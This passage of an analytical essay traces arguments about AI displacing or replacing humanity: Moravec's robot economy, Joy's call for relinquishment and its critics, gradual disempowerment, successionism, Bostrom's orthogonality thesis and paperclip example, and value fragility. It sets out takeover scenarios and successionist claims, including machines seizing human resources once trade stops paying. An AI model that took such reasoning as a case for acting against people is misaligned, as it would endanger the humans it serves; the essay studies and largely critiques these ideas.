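| 0 | $12,000 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| 10 | $19,500 | $10,500 | $30,000 |
| 15 | $24,900 | $5,100 | $24,500 |
| 18 | $28,900 | $1,100 | $7,500 |
| 19 | $30,300 | none | nothing |

For about eleven years the household can buy more and more of everything else, and its members might well think robots have made them rich. In year 19 they can no longer pay for food and shelter, however cheap other goods have become.

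The result depends on the household's income staying fixed. If that income also rose by 5 per cent a year, necessities would always take 40 per cent of it. Wages normally rise as an economy grows because employers need workers, but no employer would pay a person more than it costs to have a robot do the same job. A family that owned farmland or shares in the robot firms, however, would gain from the bidding that ruined its neighbours. Moravec's mechanism therefore threatens people who live by their work, and it threatens everyone only if humans also lose their property.

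Moravec saw some "breathing room", because no real market is completely free. Governments could tax the robot industries and support people "in high style", perhaps for a long while. He thought humanity's main job in the twenty-first century would be to keep those industries cooperative by passing laws that required them to be "nice". The Futurist describes the result as a long, idyllic retirement that might begin as early as 2050, though people might be reduced to the status of pets or animals in a nature reserve. This arrangement works only as long as human governments can enforce laws on firms that outthink them. Moravec did not claim that it would last, and his view did not depend on its lasting, because he regarded robots as humanity's rightful heirs.

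### Drift, copying and the odds of extinction

Before he quotes Moravec, Joy quotes a longer passage that he had found in a preprint of Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. It supposes that computer scientists have built machines that do everything better than people can, and it considers two cases. In the first, the machines make their own decisions. As society becomes more complex, people let machines decide more and more because the machines' decisions bring better results. Power shifts to the machines without people deliberately handing it over or the machines seizing it. In the end, people can no longer understand the decisions that keep the system running, and they depend on the machines so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide". Unlike the machine Good had imagined, which kept its operators loyal by having them well paid, these machines do not have to do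 anything to protect themselves.

In the second case, a small elite keeps control of the machines and everyone else is no longer needed. A ruthless elite might kill them, and a more humane one might lower the birth rate until they died out. A kind elite would look after them, give them hobbies and treat anyone who became dissatisfied, reducing them to the status of domestic animals.

Joy didn't learn until he turned the page that the author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people over 17 years and gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the passage's reasoning. He took his worries to Danny Hillis, who had co-founded the supercomputer company Thinking Machines. Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. This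 is a weak answer to Kaczynski's first case, because that case describes people getting used to each step.

Joy himself worried about a different danger, that robots, engineered organisms and nanobots (robots on the scale of molecules) could all copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but if a device and all its copies each made one copy a day, there would be more than a million after 20 days. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and closely guarded information, whereas Joy expected the new technologies to require only knowledge, putting mass destruction within reach of small groups. He cited the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler's warning that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. Joy thought the breakthrough to molecular "assemblers", machines that build things atom by atom, was quite likely within 20 years, but it had not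 come by 2020.

Joy's argument is weakest on robots. He calls it "only a small step" from one intelligent robot to a robot species that makes copies of itself. But a robot would need mines, chip factories and power stations to copy itself, and Joy does not discuss how it would acquire or build them. He also treats self-replication and Moravec's competition as parts of one threat, although they call for different responses. A ban on dangerous knowledge might stop a terrorist from making a plague, but it would not help a household outbid for land by law-abiding firms.

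Joy cited two estimates of humanity's overall odds. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30 per cent or more, and Kurzweil gave humanity a better than even chance of "making it through". Joy did not say what period Leslie's figure covers, but in Leslie's book it is the next five centuries, or about 7 per cent a century at a constant rate. The figure also includes every cause of extinction, so it supports general concern about the future more than any claim about robots.

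### Giving up dangerous knowledge

Joy considered two ways to live with such technologies and rejected both. Emigration into space would leave most people behind, and the dangers might follow the emigrants. Defensive shields would be dangerous themselves, because the nanotechnological immune system that Drexler had proposed for the planet might attack the life it was supposed to protect. Joy concluded that the only realistic course was relinquishment, by which he meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

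Joy cited biological weapons as a precedent. The United States had given them up unilaterally, reasoning that they were hard to create but easy for others to copy once they existed, and the treaties of 1972 and 1993 extended the ban to other countries and to chemical weapons. Joy admitted that his proposal would be harder to enforce. Nuclear work had separated fairly well into civilian and military branches, and instruments could detect a test from far away. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics were commercial from the start, so inspectors would have to examine private companies on an unprecedented scale, which would compromise privacy and trade secrets. He also wanted scientists to take something like a Hippocratic oath and to be ready to blow the whistle on colleagues.

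The precedent is less encouraging than Joy suggested. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme in violation of it. This fits Vinge's argument in his 1993 essay that every advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that laws against it would merely ensure that someone else got there first. He expected progress to continue even if every government understood the threat and feared it. Joy's own account of the Manhattan Project supports Vinge, since the physicists began work because Germany might build a bomb but continued after Germany surrendered. But Vinge's claim is too strong as a general rule. Countries have held back from technologies with obvious military value, and the temptation depends on how large the advantage is and how easily a country can hide its cheating.

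### The replies to Joy

The essay drew wide public attention. By July 2000 Joy had repeated his warnings on CNN and at Aspen Institute meetings, as Sid Karin, the director of a US supercomputing partnership, noted in a reply. Karin disagreed with most of Joy's analysis but thought Joy had started an invaluable discussion. He asked why Joy had singled out three technologies when computers were already raising hard moral questions about privacy.

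John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, thought Joy had left society out of his forecast. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, they recalled that futurists of the 1950s had predicted a small nuclear power plant in every home, while pessimists foresaw a nuclear apocalypse. Neither happened. In *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), they blamed the "tunnel vision" of technological prophecy, which makes one future look inevitable by leaving out how society and technology shape each other. Joy himself mentions that the public seemed to be rejecting unlabelled genetically modified food, which supports their case because forecasts tend to omit this kind of social resistance.

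This is a good objection to Joy's timetable and to his "small step" from one robot to a species. It is weaker against Moravec, who had included taxes and laws in his account. In that account, the market, itself a social institution, displaces people, so the objection holds only if institutions would influence technology in people's favour even after people had stopped being useful to them.

Other critics accepted at least some of the dangers but attacked Joy's remedy of relinquishment, or giving up dangerous technologies. The computer scientist Michael Dertouzos, whose reply is extracted in Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, doubted that anyone could choose the right technologies to give up. He wrote that people cannot agree even with hindsight whether cars have been good for society, yet Joy wanted such judgements in advance. This objection is fair for technologies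 with mixed effects but less persuasive for one that might cause extinction, since nobody would be left to judge it with hindsight. Max More went further in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), calling relinquishment unworkable and ethically appalling.

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, held that the technologies were inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight, but he accepted selective relinquishment. Researchers could, for instance, agree not to build machines able to replicate in the natural environment and still pursue the rest of nanotechnology. Such a narrow ban preserves most of the benefits, so fewer people have a motive to break it. It suits self-replication because engineers can identify the dangerous feature and leave it out. It does not suit Moravec's robot firms, because the ability that would ruin people is the same one that makes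 the firms useful, doing work cheaply.

Yudkowsky objected that a ban could make things worse. In *Keeping AI at bay*, a 2001 mailing-list message, he accused Joy of treating a 60 per cent existential risk and a 20 per cent one as identical disasters. Someone who thinks this way will accept a near certainty of a worse danger, such as rogue groups developing AI in secret, for a tiny chance of escaping the immediate one. For example, if open development carries a 20 per cent risk and secret development a 60 per cent risk, and a ban removes all risk if it holds but leads to secret development if it fails, then the risk under the ban is (1 − *q*) × 60 per cent, where *q* is the probability that it holds. This is below 20 per cent only when *q* is greater than two thirds.

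The calculation shows why the chance of successful enforcement matters so much, but it treats the 20 per cent as fixed. A delay could reduce that figure if researchers used the time to learn how to build safe machines. This is the obvious answer to Yudkowsky, who asked anyone who favoured slowing down to explain in detail why it would reduce risk. He later changed his mind about a ban, and in 2023 he called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large AI training runs.

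### What the divergence argument kept

The divergence argument kept Moravec's idea that people can die as a side effect when something more capable uses the matter and energy they need. After a career spent trying to make software reliable, Joy thought that people overestimate their ability to design things, and the argument's third premise applies a similar doubt to the design of goals. The argument also kept Vinge's claim about bans, as a reason to work on making the first very capable machine safe.

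The divergence argument no longer includes the market that Moravec described. In his account, many firms with acceptable goals together produce a result that nobody chose, whether they take ten years or a hundred. The divergence argument replaces them with one optimizer that has the wrong goal, and that goal gives it reasons to acquire resources whether or not it has rivals. This change follows from the premise about speed, because if one machine can leave all others behind within weeks, there is no time for prices to put anybody under pressure. The argument also no longer includes Kaczynski's slow drift into dependence and his controlling elite, or Joy's terrorists and his call for relinquishment.

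In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom asked what competition would do to a population of digital minds that could copy and edit themselves. Some might hand over more and more of their mental work to efficient specialised modules, until no conscious being was left. In another scenario, the minds stay conscious but give up play, love, art and conversation, because rivals that spend the time working make more copies. In both, technology continues to advance while the things that make it worth having disappear. Bostrom had called this kind of slow loss a whimper in 2002. Owning shares would not protect people from it, because it could happen even if they became the machines themselves.

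Bostrom's solution was a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. In *What is a Singleton?*, he explained that such an agency could change which traits help a population to multiply. For example, it could tax copying and subsidise minds that still valued leisure. The main drawback, he acknowledged, is that a singleton has no competitors. When a single state adopts a ruinous system, its competitors may overtake it, but if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilization does too. Preventing the outcome that Moravec described may therefore require the concentration of power that is the danger in the divergence argument.

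### The return of displacement in 2025

The idea that competition could displace humans returned in January 2025, when Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any sudden jump in AI capability and without machines that plot against people. They argued that economies, states and cultures serve human interests as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on people. Firms need workers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have reasons to keep people alive, educated and reasonably content. Wages make up about 60 per cent of US output, and consumer spending, much of it paid for from those wages, makes up about 70 per cent. If AI took over the work, workers would lose those wages, and firms would have less reason to make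 what people want.

In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich but no longer steer the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs. One route to this is almost the same as Moravec's squeeze. AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and necessities become unaffordable while total output grows. The paper cites neither Moravec nor Joy. The nearest predecessor it discusses is a 2018 chapter by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who considered whether fast-multiplying machines could price people out of necessities and leave them too weak to defend their property. Kulveit and colleagues also compare the people of such a future to cattle on an industrial farm, much as Kaczynski compared them to domestic animals.

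Falling incomes can make necessities unaffordable, just as rising prices can. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) represents gradual disempowerment as a sequence in which capable AI comes into wide use, people lose their jobs, and they then cannot afford to survive. If the household in the table kept paying $12,000 for necessities but lost 5 per cent of its income each year, it would be unable to afford them in year 18.

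Kulveit and colleagues trust taxes much less than Moravec did. They recommend taxing AI revenues but expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps, because countries that limit AI may fall behind countries that do not. Redistribution also replaces an economic problem with a political one. A government that was funded by AI profits and paid its citizens an income would resemble an oil state, which can neglect its people because it does not depend on their taxes. If its police and soldiers were automated, the government would also have less reason to fear a revolt. Kulveit and colleagues do not think ownership offers secure protection either. They cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who pointed out that English landowners lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting from a strong position. Most of those landowners did not starve, however, so the comparison supports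 relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment.

The sociological objection to Joy has returned too. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, with feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. He argues that people interpret events and organise against them, as the Luddites did when they broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and as Hollywood's writers did when they went on strike in 2023 over issues that included AI. The workers whom AI threatens are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. Jedlička also expects different paths in the United States, the European Union and China, because their institutions differ too much for a uniform decline. The first great disruption might come from conflict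 over the expected arrival of very capable AI, before the technology exists. He calls such a disruption a "social singularity".

Jedlička overstates the first charge, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss regulation, taxes and protest, and explain why they expect each to weaken. Jedlička's case for resistance is strongest in the early stages, while strikes still hurt employers and governments still rely on human police. Replacing those workers and police would later remove the leverage that earlier movements had. He concedes that even the Luddites had little lasting direct effect. But early resistance could change the laws and forms of ownership in place during the later stages.

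Another difficulty is that Kulveit and colleagues assume that people may lose control even if AI systems follow their instructions faithfully. Faithful and very capable advisers could presumably warn their users about this and help them coordinate, and the paper itself proposes AI delegates that would represent people's interests. Kulveit and colleagues would have to reply that each user has reasons to ask for something else. For example, a company director who asks how to survive the next quarter will get good advice on replacing staff, and so will every competitor.

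## Robots as heirs, and whether intelligence brings good values

Moravec could write cheerfully about robots that price people out of existence because he thought of the robots as humanity's children. Successionism, as it is now called, is the view that it would be acceptable or good for machines to replace humanity as its heirs. It threatens the conclusion of the divergence argument, because a takeover by worthy heirs might not be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. But it assumes that very intelligent machines would have good values, and by the argument's second premise, nobody can take that for granted.

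### Culture as the carrier of inheritance

Moravec first made his case at length in *Mind Children* (1988). Genes define most organisms almost completely, but people also depend on what other people have learned. A baby born 20,000 years ago had much the same genes as a baby born today, but only the modern one could become a pilot. Moravec observed that this cultural information is stored outside the genes, in nervous systems, libraries and computers, and was growing rapidly. Culture still needed biological humans to sustain it, but machines were doing more of the work every year. He argued that once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture would pass directly from one generation of machines to the next and would no longer need human DNA.

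Moravec called this a genetic takeover, a term he borrowed from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith and used again in the subtitle of *Human Culture* (1989). Cairns-Smith had proposed that life began as self-copying clay crystals, which used carbon compounds until those compounds could copy themselves and displaced the clay. In Moravec's version, people are in the position of the clay. The comparison illustrates how a line of descent might continue after its material has changed completely. It doesn't help decide whether the change would matter, because people, unlike clay crystals, have something to lose by disappearing.

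Moravec thought that people need not lose very much, because he held that a person is a pattern of mental processes that could continue in other material. *Superhumanism*, a 1995 *Wired* interview by Charles Platt, describes Moravec's thought experiment in which a robot surgeon removes a conscious patient's brain layer by layer and replaces each layer with a simulation, until the skull is empty and the mind is running on a computer. Moravec also thought that machines might preserve minds better than biology, which destroys a mind with every death. A person's genes usually survive in children and other relatives, but much of what the person has learned is lost.

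This would be an advantage for anyone whose mind a surgeon had actually copied. But most of the robots in Moravec's forecast descend from human culture in general, through engineering and software, and would not preserve any particular person's memories. Critics still found his ideas alarming. According to Platt, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum called *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and the mathematician Roger Penrose twice used the word "horrific" in a long essay about Moravec's ideas.

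### Whether a machine culture would be safer

Moravec's other main reason for welcoming the robots was that a growing machine culture could survive disasters that would kill a human one. Sooner or later, he told Platt, "something big will come along that we cannot deal with", perhaps a great shift in climate or an unstable sun. Robots do not need air, can work in zero gravity and can be shielded from radiation, so they could spread far beyond the reach of any single disaster.

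Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose a civilization has ten settlements, each with a 10 per cent chance of being destroyed in a given century. If the disasters are independent, the chance of losing all ten in that century is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. A species confined to one planet, with the same odds, has a one in ten chance of dying out.

However, the disasters may not be independent. In *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993), the machines are linked by a network over which they trade inventions, skills and whole personalities, and software parasites evolve to exploit them. A parasite that spread through such a network could reach every settlement. If the chance of this happening in a century were 1 per cent, the civilization's total risk would be at least 1 per cent, no matter how many settlements it had. The argument also gives people no reason to disappear. They could build machines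 to deflect asteroids, or settle in space themselves. The survival of machines would count as humanity's survival only if the machines were its heirs.

### Minsky's mind-children

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, took up the phrase "mind-children" in a *Scientific American* article, *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Minsky, 1994). Surgeons already replaced some worn-out organs, and he expected them to replace all the others in time, ending with the brain. People would add devices to the brain, perhaps through millions of tiny electrodes in the bundle of nerves that joins its two halves, and would eventually find a substitute for every part. Since they would then have turned themselves into machines, Minsky saw little sense in asking whether machines would replace "us".

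He thought people needed such changes because the human brain had reached its limits. The psychologist Thomas Landauer had reviewed experiments on memory and found that nobody could learn and retain more than about two bits of information per second for long. At that rate, a person who studied twelve hours a day for a hundred years would store about three billion bits, less than a compact disc could hold. An artificial mind might run a million times faster than a brain, so half a minute would seem as long to it as a year.

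Minsky's answer to the question in his title was "Yes, but they will be our children." The word "children" covers both a woman who replaces her neurons one by one, and could keep her memories and attachments throughout, and a very different case, a mind built from scratch that starts with whatever its designers put into it. Minsky recognised this difficulty. He asked what mind-children should know, how many of them people should make and who should decide their attributes, and he thought no popular ethical system was ready for such questions. His answer is therefore comforting only if someone resolves these questions well and the designers act on the results.

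### Will it happen, may it happen, would it be good?

The case for machine heirs contains three claims that people can accept or reject separately.

| Claim | Moravec's reason | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines will replace humanity | Robots will do every job better, and progress will not stop | Lasting human control, or machines that live alongside people |
| It is permissible to let them | People will freely choose to buy the robots | Serious harm to people who never agreed |
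| It would be good | The robots will continue human culture with greater abilities | Heirs that care about nothing worthwhile |

Moravec gave his forecast a probability of at least 50 per cent. He told Platt that people like himself were "mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder". The writer Kevin Kelly, on his website The Technium, accepts the comparison of robots with children but considers replacement unlikely. He argues that it is much easier for a newcomer to invent a new niche than to take an occupied one, and that most extinctions have other causes, such as changes in climate. This is a reasonable expectation about species with different needs, but it is less reassuring if the machines' new niches require the land and energy that people use. A forecast alone also cannot justify what it predicts. Everyone alive will probably die within about 120 years, but few people conclude that it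 is permissible to kill them sooner.

The argument from free choice is weaker. Moravec imagined people buying a cleaning robot, then one that learned, then one that seemed conscious and had their interests at heart. But someone who buys a cleaning robot does not thereby agree to human extinction, either for themselves or for a neighbour who never bought one. When Platt asked about the rights of people who disliked such progress, Moravec answered that they would "get used to it".

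He defended the value of the outcome by comparing it with ordinary parenthood. The robots would be "a continuation of us", and would no more mean humanity's extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults. He also expected them to recreate their ancestors in simulations. The comparison overlooks how much children inherit biologically. They are born with human brains, including the capacity for affection, curiosity and boredom, and their parents do not have to know how any of it works. Robots would have only what someone had managed to build into them or what they had learned.

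### Why the heirs were supposed to be decent

The claim that succession would be good therefore also assumes that the heirs would share human values or improve on them. A description of *Robot* quotes Moravec as saying that intelligent machines will "share our goals and values". He did not treat this as needing proof, but *The Age of Robots* contains three possible reasons for it: design, reputation and natural selection.

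Moravec thought engineers could make robots that enjoyed serving people, much as evolution had produced the worker castes of social insects. They could also build a version of corporate law into automated firms, which would then be "happy to die to ensure their legality". But these safeguards would apply mainly on Earth. When a parent company failed, its research division in space would be left without customers, taxes or supervision. The division's built-in laws would rarely apply, and Moravec expected them to matter less and less as the machines redesigned themselves. In the 1995 interview, he agreed with Platt that the system was unstable and that everything depended on how people created it.

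Reputation might replace the laws where they stopped working. A person can keep up relationships with about 200 others, but a superintelligent machine could remember its dealings with billions. Cheats would find no partners, so machines would have good reason to be honest and cooperative. "Why choose to become a psychopath?" Moravec asked. This is a plausible account of how machines would treat other machines that had something to trade, but humans would have very little to offer them.

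Moravec expected natural selection to determine the machines' basic principles in the long run. Each machine would have a "constitution" of principles that it seldom changed, and the constitutions that worked best would spread, becoming "both the DNA and the moral code" of the new world. But selection favours whatever spreads, which need not be what people value. In the same essay, machines eat any neighbour that falls behind and reuse its matter and energy, and Moravec adds that this may routinely happen to humans who stay on Earth too long before joining them. His heirs could be courteous to their equals and still treat people as raw material, so his account gives little support to the premise he needed.

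### Yudkowsky changes his mind

Yudkowsky at first had a more ambitious reason for confidence. In *Staring into the Singularity*, he wrote that "our sole responsibility is to produce something smarter than we are". He believed that a superintelligence would work out what was right better than any human could, and would then do it. If that were true, nobody would need to pass values on to the machines, because they would arrive at good values through their own intelligence.

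He had an argument for building such a machine even if he was unsure whether any objective morality existed. Let *p* be the probability that it does, and let *D* be how much better it would then be to build the machine than not to build it. If there is no objective morality, he reasoned, nothing matters and every choice is worth zero. The advantage of building the machine is then

p × D + (1 − p) × 0 = p × D,

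which is positive however small *p* is, as long as it is above zero. The possibility that life has no meaning drops out of the calculation.

The argument depends largely on assigning a value of zero to the case where no objective morality exists. Suppose instead that people's lives and wishes would still matter in that case, and that a machine without moral guidance would do harm of size *L*. The advantage becomes p × D − (1 − p) × L. If *D* is 100 and *L* is 1,000, building the machine makes sense only if *p* is above about 0.91. The argument also assumes that a machine that discovered what was right would want to do it.

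In a mailing-list message of 14 September 2000, Yudkowsky was halfway through changing his mind. More than two years earlier, he had thought that an AI's builders did not need to give it any goals of their own. It would start with "interim" goals, such as finding out whether life had a meaning, and proceed from there. Now he wanted to add default goals for the AI to follow if it found no objective morality. He had made the same change in his own thinking, which gave him some confidence because he planned to build a mind whose goals were structured like his. He still expected to know enough about trustworthiness by the time the AI was finished. He also claimed that he could write a complete set of instructions for a ruling superintelligence that same day, if he relied on some dangerous shortcuts. The message opens with a promise to write a web page devoted to Friendly AI.

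He told this story in a series of autobiographical posts on *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he called his old argument elaborate and only supposedly formal. He now thought it had wrongly equated what is right with an argument that would persuade every possible mind. The default goals had begun as insurance against an unlikely case. But to design them, he had to work out in detail how a machine could have any goals at all, which gradually undermined the idea that good ones would appear by themselves. By about 2003, he had come to think of an AI as a process that steers the future towards whatever its goals specify. He concluded that his original plan could have destroyed the world if it had worked.

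People often tidy up their past when they write about it, but the message of 2000 confirms the intermediate stage. Yudkowsky had wanted the opposite of the second premise to be true and had planned his life around it, so the premise was not simply a prejudice against machines that he had held from the start. His change of mind does not show that the later view is correct.

### Paperclips and the orthogonality thesis

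In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom gave the best-known example of high intelligence combined with a worthless goal. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a serious mistake and builds a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips. It converts first the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom chose paperclips as an arbitrary goal, not as a prediction. The machine does not hate anyone, and its reasoning is sound, since turning planets into factories is a good way to make more paperclips.

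In the same paper, he wrote that a superintelligence would answer ethical questions better than people do, to the extent that reasoning and evidence can settle them. So he could accept the young Yudkowsky's view that a superintelligence would know what was right, but deny that it would necessarily care about doing it. A fraudster, for example, may understand what honesty requires and use that knowledge to seem honest.

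Nine years later, Bostrom (2012) turned the example into a general claim, the orthogonality thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, Bostrom's term for a supergoal. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The thesis's name compares intelligence and goals to the two axes of a graph, which are at right angles, so a point's position along one doesn't limit its position along the other.

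Bostrom first tried to weaken the intuition that a clever mind must resemble a human one. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us because we know only human minds, but their brains were almost identical compared with the range of minds that could exist. Even an alien would probably have evolved, and so might care about food, injury or offspring, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these. His examples of goals it might have instead were counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay and calculating the digits of pi for ever. He added that such simple goals would be easier to build into a machine than human values.

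His main argument is that a search for good plans can serve any goal. A case from drug research shows this on a small scale. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals described an experiment with a program they used to find new medicines. The program normally penalised molecules that were likely to be toxic. When the researchers rewarded toxicity instead, it proposed 40,000 candidate molecules in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX and others that it predicted to be deadlier. The change had not made the program worse at chemistry. However, it was a narrow tool that could not reflect on its purpose, and critics of the orthogonality thesis mostly have in mind machines that can.

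Bostrom also drew support from David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every fact about ethics and still have no motive to act on any of them. Bostrom did not want the thesis to depend on Hume, so he described three ways it could hold even if Hume was wrong. A strong enough desire might override any motive that came from belief. A machine might be highly intelligent without having the particular beliefs that motivate action. Or it might be so alien that it had nothing corresponding to human beliefs and desires.

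The thesis has minor exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis concerns only what is possible, not how often intelligent machines would in fact have bad goals. Bostrom also noted that it does not imply that giving a machine a chosen goal would be easy. The divergence argument needs a further reason to expect bad goals, and its third premise, that good goals are hard to specify, is meant to provide one. Bostrom thought that a faithful simulation of a human brain might inherit human motives, although the copying or later enhancement could easily corrupt them. Moravec's and Minsky's descriptions of robots as humanity's children fit such simulations best.

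### Moral truth, cooperation and two kinds of intelligence

According to moral realism, some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If so, a superintelligence might discover moral truths as it discovers truths in physics. Some realists add that anyone who fully grasps a moral truth is moved to act on it. Together, these views would support what Yudkowsky believed in 1996.

Bostrom replied that a machine could be excellent at planning and still lack whatever faculty is necessary for full moral understanding. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future suffering except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and who would gladly accept agony next Tuesday to avoid mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom did not dispute that, but pointed out that the man could still be brilliant at arranging for all his pain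 to fall on Tuesdays.

The reply works because Bostrom defined intelligence narrowly. He had good reason to: if a machine would demolish someone's house to build a factory, its ability to achieve its goals matters more to that person than whether philosophers would call it rational. A moral realist can still doubt that a machine would in practice have this ability without moral knowledge, since one that was very good at discovering truths in every other subject might be expected to discover moral ones too. Even then, humanity would not necessarily be safe, because the machine might discover that the right thing to do was to replace people with happier beings. The young Yudkowsky would have accepted that result, and so would many successionists.

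Mark Waser, an AI researcher, offered a reason for hope that does not depend on the existence of moral truths. In papers from 2008 onwards, he argued that ethics is an attractor, a state that a system tends to move towards from many different starting points. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with help, and agents that harm others lose help and make enemies. Waser therefore expected intelligent machines to become cooperative whatever their goals were. Moravec's argument from reputation had the same structure.

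How far this argument holds depends on what each side can offer the other. Suppose that trade with people is worth 10 units a year to a machine that plans 50 years ahead, and that it could instead seize their resources once for 300 units. Trade brings 500 units in total, so the machine keeps trading. Now suppose that it can build robots that supply the same 10 units a year and take almost no resources to build and run. It can then seize the resources and still get 500 units from the robots, for a total of 800. Waser's argument is convincing for agents that need one another, and fear of retaliation or doubts about its own strength might restrain a machine for longer. But the divergence argument is about a machine far more capable than everyone else. Cooperation of this kind also lasts only while it benefits the machine, whereas people usually want an ethical neighbour to leave them alone even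 when cooperation no longer benefits it.

In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued that the case for existential risk uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. The premise that machines will surpass people and escape their control requires general intelligence, the broad ability that humans have, which includes thinking about which goals are worth pursuing. The other premise, the orthogonality thesis, is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. The conclusion does not follow if the word changes meaning between the premises, and they held that at least one premise is false if the meaning stays the same.

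This is a fair complaint about careless versions of the argument. A machine that could outwit every government would have to understand people, including their moral reasoning, and it would be odd if it could think about everything except its own purpose. But being able to think about a goal does not give a machine a reason to abandon it. A paperclip maximizer could judge whether paperclips were worth making only by the number of paperclips, because it has no other standard. People who change their deepest goals usually do so because they have many values that can conflict, such as ambition and love of family, and a machine with a similar mixture might revise its goals too. Müller and Cannon are right that nobody should simply assume that a generally intelligent mind would have a fixed goal. To defeat the argument, though, they would have to show that reflection leads machines away from dangerous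 goals, and the distinction between two kinds of intelligence does not show that. They also granted that badly designed or misused instrumental AI could do very significant damage.

### Fragile value and the charge of bias

In *Value Is Fragile*, a post from January 2009, Yudkowsky argued against the successionist's hope that machines would end up with values close enough to human ones even if intelligence does not bring good values. He claimed that a future without detailed and reliable inheritance from human values would contain "almost nothing of worth". Getting most of the values right might not be enough, just as dialling nine of the ten digits in a telephone number correctly does not reach someone 90 per cent similar to the person you meant to call.

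One of Yudkowsky's examples was a mind that had almost every human value but could not be bored. It might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. Another mind might keep every human value except concern for conscious experience, and fill the universe with busy machinery that felt nothing. Yudkowsky treated some values as factors to be multiplied. If the worth of a future were the sum of ten equal parts, losing one would reduce it by 10 per cent, but if it were their product, losing one would reduce it to zero.

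Yudkowsky's examples make it plausible that a few human values work like factors, but he did not show that most do, or that machines would be likely to lose one of those few. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, pointed out in 2024 that the argument may prove too much. People's values also differ, and if small differences ruin a future, then a future shaped by another person's ideals might be nearly worthless by one's own. Anyone who finds that absurd has some reason to think value less fragile than Yudkowsky claimed. Yudkowsky could answer that humans share a brain design and so differ from one another much less than machines might differ from humans.

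Successionists reply more directly that Yudkowsky is biased in favour of his own kind, because he judges the future by human standards and so is bound to think badly of a future with other standards. The physicist Max Tegmark recalled a party in 2015 at which Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of being a "speciesist" for wanting to protect humanity from digital life. The word comes from the debate about animals, where a speciesist is someone who treats a being's interests as less important merely because of its species.

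The accusation is justified against someone who would reject a civilization of happy, curious and affectionate machines only because they were made of silicon. But Yudkowsky said he would welcome strange minds as long as they led lives worth caring about, and he objected to a future of paperclips. He also observed that judging a change to be an improvement requires a standard, and that people can only use the standards they already have. This applies to successionists too, since the consciousness, knowledge or complexity they praise are also human ideals. The philosopher Bernard Williams went further in his essay *The Human Prejudice*, arguing that loyalty to humanity is not like racism and needs no cosmic justification. He thought people could reasonably resist even benevolent and much wiser aliens who decided that the world would be better without humans.

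Robin Hanson made a different version of the charge of bias in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), which called for people to let their artificial descendants choose what they will become. He has argued for years that much of the fear of AI is fear of the future. Human descendants would also change beyond recognition over thousands of years, and most people accept this without trying to lock in their great-grandchildren's values. This is a good challenge to anyone who wants to preserve present values exactly. But human descendants would start from human nature and would probably change over many generations, whereas a faulty machine might differ from people as soon as it is built.

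### Successionists in 2025 and 2026

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, which trains machines by reward, is a prominent recent defender of succession. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called succession inevitable. His four reasons were that humanity has no single authority that could decide how to run the world and enforce its decision, that researchers will work out how intelligence functions, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He said the successors might include enhanced humans as well as AI systems.

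All four reasons support the prediction that replacement will happen. Sutton's case that it would be good was closer to Moravec's view. He saw the move from living things that copy themselves to intelligence that people design and understand as a great stage in the history of the universe. He also thought people could choose whether to regard the machines as their offspring and be proud of them, but that choice does not affect how the machines behave.

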